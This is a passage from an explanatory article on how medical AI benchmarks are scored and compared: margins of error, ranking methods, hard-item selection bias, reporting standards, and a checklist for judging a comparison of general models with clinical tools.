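OpenMedEval has so many questions that the formula above gives a margin of less than 0.2 points for every model. Bi and colleagues also calculated a margin that treats the 93 datasets as the sample, which is larger because a model's accuracy varies between datasets. This gives an interval of 80.7% to 82.9% for DeepSeek-R1-70B, which scored 81.8%, and 73.8% to 78.2% for the 671-billion-parameter version, which scored 76.0%.

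The narrow margin applies to further questions from the same exams, and the wider margin applies to other exams of a similar kind. Bi and colleagues use the wider margin to compare models. They also compare the models on each dataset and count how many datasets favour each model, to show when a lead comes from only a few exams.

### Three ways to sum up a suite

A macro-average is the average of a model's task scores. To get a mean rank, testers place the models in order on each task and average each model's places. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, counting every rival on every task. In this invented example, three models take four tests, scored in percent:

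| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 91 | 90 | 85 |
| Billing codes | 52 | 50 | 51 |
| Trial matching | 71 | 70 | 66 |
| Calculations | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Macro-average | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.8 |
| Mean rank | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Win rate | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Model A has the best mean rank and win rate but the lowest macro-average, because it wins three tasks by one point each and loses the fourth, calculation, by 20 points. Model B would be the safer choice for a hospital that needs all four tasks, while Model A would be safer for one that never needs calculations.

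Without ties, mean rank and win rate always put the models in the same order. With M models, one that comes in place r on a task has beaten M − r of its M − 1 rivals, so:

win rate = (M − mean rank) / (M − 1)

For model A, this is (3 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.75.

Both measures ignore the size of a win, and both depend on which other models take part. Suppose three weak models join the example. They come last on the first three tasks, but each scores between 31 and 44 on calculations. Model A falls to sixth place on that task and its mean rank becomes 2.25, while B stays at 2.0 and takes the lead, although neither model's answers have changed. A macro-average doesn't depend on the other models, but tasks with widely spread scores influence it more than tasks on which all models score about the same.

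### Rankings in MedHELM

In MedHELM, DeepSeek R1 had the highest win rate, 0.66 against 0.64 for o3-mini, but o3-mini had the highest macro-average, 0.77 against 0.75. Bedi and colleagues attribute o3-mini's macro-average to its strong results in clinical decision support. Each model took part in 280 comparisons (35 benchmarks with eight other models each), so R1's lead in win rate amounts to about six comparisons. A win counts in full even if its margin is far smaller than the benchmark can reliably detect. By the formula above, R1's win rate among the nine models means its average place was 3.7.

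The *Nature Medicine* version of the suite, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), has 37 benchmarks. The two additions appear to be the exam collections MedQA and MedMCQA. R1 no longer leads on win rate but ties with o3-mini at 0.66, and both models' macro-averages are unchanged.

The journal version also compares medical rankings with general leaderboards. Gemini 2.0 Flash drops from the 86th percentile to the 44th and GPT-4o from the 80th to the 56th, and the paper concludes that general benchmarks can't reliably predict medical ability. The medical percentiles are places among nine models: sixth is the 44th percentile and fifth is the 56th. No place among nine models gives 86 or 80, so the general percentiles must come from a different group, probably a larger one that includes many weaker models. A model near the top of that group can be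 sixth among nine leading models without being worse at medicine than at general tasks.

### Rankings in BioMol-LLM-Bench

Xu and colleagues ranked 13 models by mean rank over 23 of their 26 tasks, leaving out three that no model could do. Nemotron Nano came first. TxGemma came tenth, although it was the best at predicting reaction products and describing protein functions.

TxGemma's low place comes almost entirely from the eleven tasks with numerical answers. With no readable numbers, it ranked 12th each time. Llama 3.1 8B failed in the same way but ranked 13th each time, so the order of the last two places is arbitrary. The paper's table makes it possible to recalculate the ranking without these tasks:

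| Model | Mean rank, 23 tasks | Place | Mean rank, 12 tasks without numerical answers | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 4.0 | 1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.9 | 2 | 4.3 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.0 | 3 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.8 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| TxGemma 9B | 8.8 | 10 | 5.9 | 5 (tied) |

Which model ranks first therefore depends on the choice of tasks. Nemotron did well on the numerical tasks, but all the models had large errors on some of them, and a mean rank counts the least bad model the same as a good one. Nemotron ranked first overall despite coming last on protein functions and tenth on reaction products.

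### Why the order hardly changed in OpenMedEval

Bi and colleagues compared their macro-average with an average that weights the six exam categories by number of questions. Over 172 models, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.999, where 1 means the same order. A high correlation is easy to reach when the models range from half a billion to 671 billion parameters, since hardly any method would put the smallest near the top. The two rankings also had the same top ten models in the same order, which is more convincing evidence that they agree.

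The order was stable because nearly all the datasets are Chinese multiple-choice exams, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. MedHELM and BioMol-LLM-Bench combine very different tasks, so which model ranks first depends on how the scores are combined.

The ranking on OpenMedEval's two English datasets matched the overall ranking less closely, with a correlation of 0.857. The overall ranking reflects the Chinese exams almost entirely, so it is a poor guide for a clinic that works in English. Bi and colleagues report the English results separately but don't rank the models on them.

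### Averages of unlike metrics

An average of accuracy, F1 and an AI jury's ratings has no clear unit, even when all three run from 0 to 1. An F1 of 0.5 on billing codes may be a better result than a jury score of 0.75 for a discharge note.

A model's average on LingLanMedBench depends heavily on the averaging method, and Hua and colleagues use two. Their tables average all 42 measures, so a task scored by precision, recall and F1 counts three times, while the licensing exam counts once. One of their figures instead averages the measures within each of seven types of task and then averages the seven results. DeepSeek-R1 scores 51.1 by the first method and about 64 by the second. The same model leads under both methods, but comparing one model's average from the tables with another's from the figure could create a false gap of about 13 points.

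### Hard items chosen from the models' own errors

When scores are high, testers often pick out the hardest items. Hua and colleagues gave each item a difficulty value:

difficulty = (1 − μ) + 0.5 × σ

Here μ is the average score of the 14 tested models on that item, and σ is the variance of their scores. The 400 most difficult items in each subtask form the hard subset.

Selecting the items that models missed most often lowers scores even when no item is harder than the others. Suppose a subtask has 2,000 items and each of 14 models has an 80% chance of answering any item correctly. By chance, some items will be missed by more models than others. The models would average about 65% on the 400 most-missed items, but about 80% if they answered those items again.

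Chance cannot explain most of the drop in scores between LingLanMedBench's full set and its hard subset. When choosing a treatment principle from five options, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 78.7% to 22.8%. But selecting the hard questions also distorts the ranking of models. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest score of all 14 models on the full set for this task (68.2%) and the highest on the hard subset (33.5%). Baichuan-M2 scored 15.3% on the hard subset, below the 20% expected from guessing.

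The likely reason is that seven of the 14 models belong to the Qwen3 family. If related models make the same mistakes, the hard subset will consist largely of items that Qwen models get wrong, and a model with different weaknesses will look better on it. Any model released later would have the same advantage, because its errors weren't used to select the items, so its higher score could be mistaken for progress. Testers can avoid this by choosing the hard items with models they leave out of the comparison.

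### Versions, settings and private data

A model's name often isn't enough to identify it. "DeepSeek-R1" may mean the original model or one of its smaller versions, which scored quite differently in OpenMedEval. MedHELM gives dated versions for most of its models, such as GPT-4o of 13 May 2024.

Settings can differ within a single study. In LingLanMedBench, Hua and colleagues ran the GPT models at medium reasoning effort because at high effort they often exceeded the 8,192-token limit, so GPT-5's scores there don't show what it can do at full effort. Access to tools matters even more on some tasks. With prediction software, an 8-billion-parameter Llama matched DeepSeek-V3.1.

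Private test sets make results harder to check. Outsiders can't see MedHELM's 14 private benchmarks, but they can submit a model through the project's code repository. The team runs it on a secure system and publishes the result. The journal version also tested three small open models, but only on the benchmarks open to everyone, so their averages can't be compared directly with those of the nine main models.

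Human scores are even harder to compare. Several MedHELM benchmarks have human results from their original papers, but the journal version warns that these aren't directly comparable because the studies used different task definitions, participants and scoring methods.

### Shared software and reporting standards

One remedy is to use a shared testing program, often called a harness, that fixes the prompts, the answer extraction and the metrics. LM Eval Harness and OpenCompass are widely used for general tests. MedHELM, from Bedi and colleagues, is a software package that stores datasets in a standard format and runs models from different companies through one interface. The open version of the BRIDGE leaderboard has more than 50 freely available clinical datasets in nine languages, so anyone can rerun its tests.

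A shared evaluation program makes scores easier to compare only if it produced all of them, because programs differ in how they extract answers. Open datasets make it easier for test items to end up in training data.

Reporting standards are the other remedy. Bi and colleagues cite TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for studies of language models in health care, which recommends that researchers publish computing requirements alongside performance. They kept the five solved examples, temperature, token limit, extraction rules, software and type of hardware the same for all 172 models. Their paper describes these settings in unusual detail and lists what they didn't record. They let each model use its own chat format, since an unfamiliar one could have lowered its score for reasons unrelated to medicine.

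### A checklist for one comparison

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that general models beat two specialised products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. The result matters because OpenEvidence's maker estimates that about 40% of physicians use it, according to an article by the journalist Spichak on the dispute that followed. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores from the later journal version. On US licensing questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

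Before setting any two of these numbers side by side, a reader should check the following:

1. **Items.** The three exam scores fit a sample of 500 questions, with 487, 448 and 442 right answers. They are comparable with each other if every system answered the same 500. They aren't comparable with GPT-6.1 Sol's 96.9%, which comes from the full set of 1,273.
2. **Margin of error.** On 500 questions, Gemini's lead of 7.8 points over OpenEvidence is far too large to be luck. The gap of 1.2 points between OpenEvidence and UpToDate could easily be luck.
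3. **Scoring rule and grader.** OpenAI reported 59.8 for its model o3 on the full HealthBench. A newer model could explain part of the distance to 88.0, but so could a different selection of conversations, a different formula or a different AI judge, which alone has moved a HealthBench score by more than 11 points.
4. **Version and date.** "GPT" and "Gemini" each cover several generations of models. The makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate can also change their products at any time, so a score for either needs the date of the test.
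5. **Tools and settings.** Products of this kind can draw on medical literature. The comparison changes depending on whether the general models could search the web and how long they could reason.
6. **Contamination.** Any of the five systems may have trained on the licensing questions.
7. **Purpose.** Because HealthBench favours long answers, a product that gives doctors short ones would lose points for doing what its users want.

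A journal reviewer in the *Peer Review File* (2026) accepted that the main observation might be "directionally correct" but found fundamental flaws in the study's design and conclusions. By this checklist, Gemini's lead over OpenEvidence on the exam questions is the most solid result, provided contamination didn't help one system more than the other. The HealthBench gap is three times as large, but it depends much more on how the graders marked the answers.
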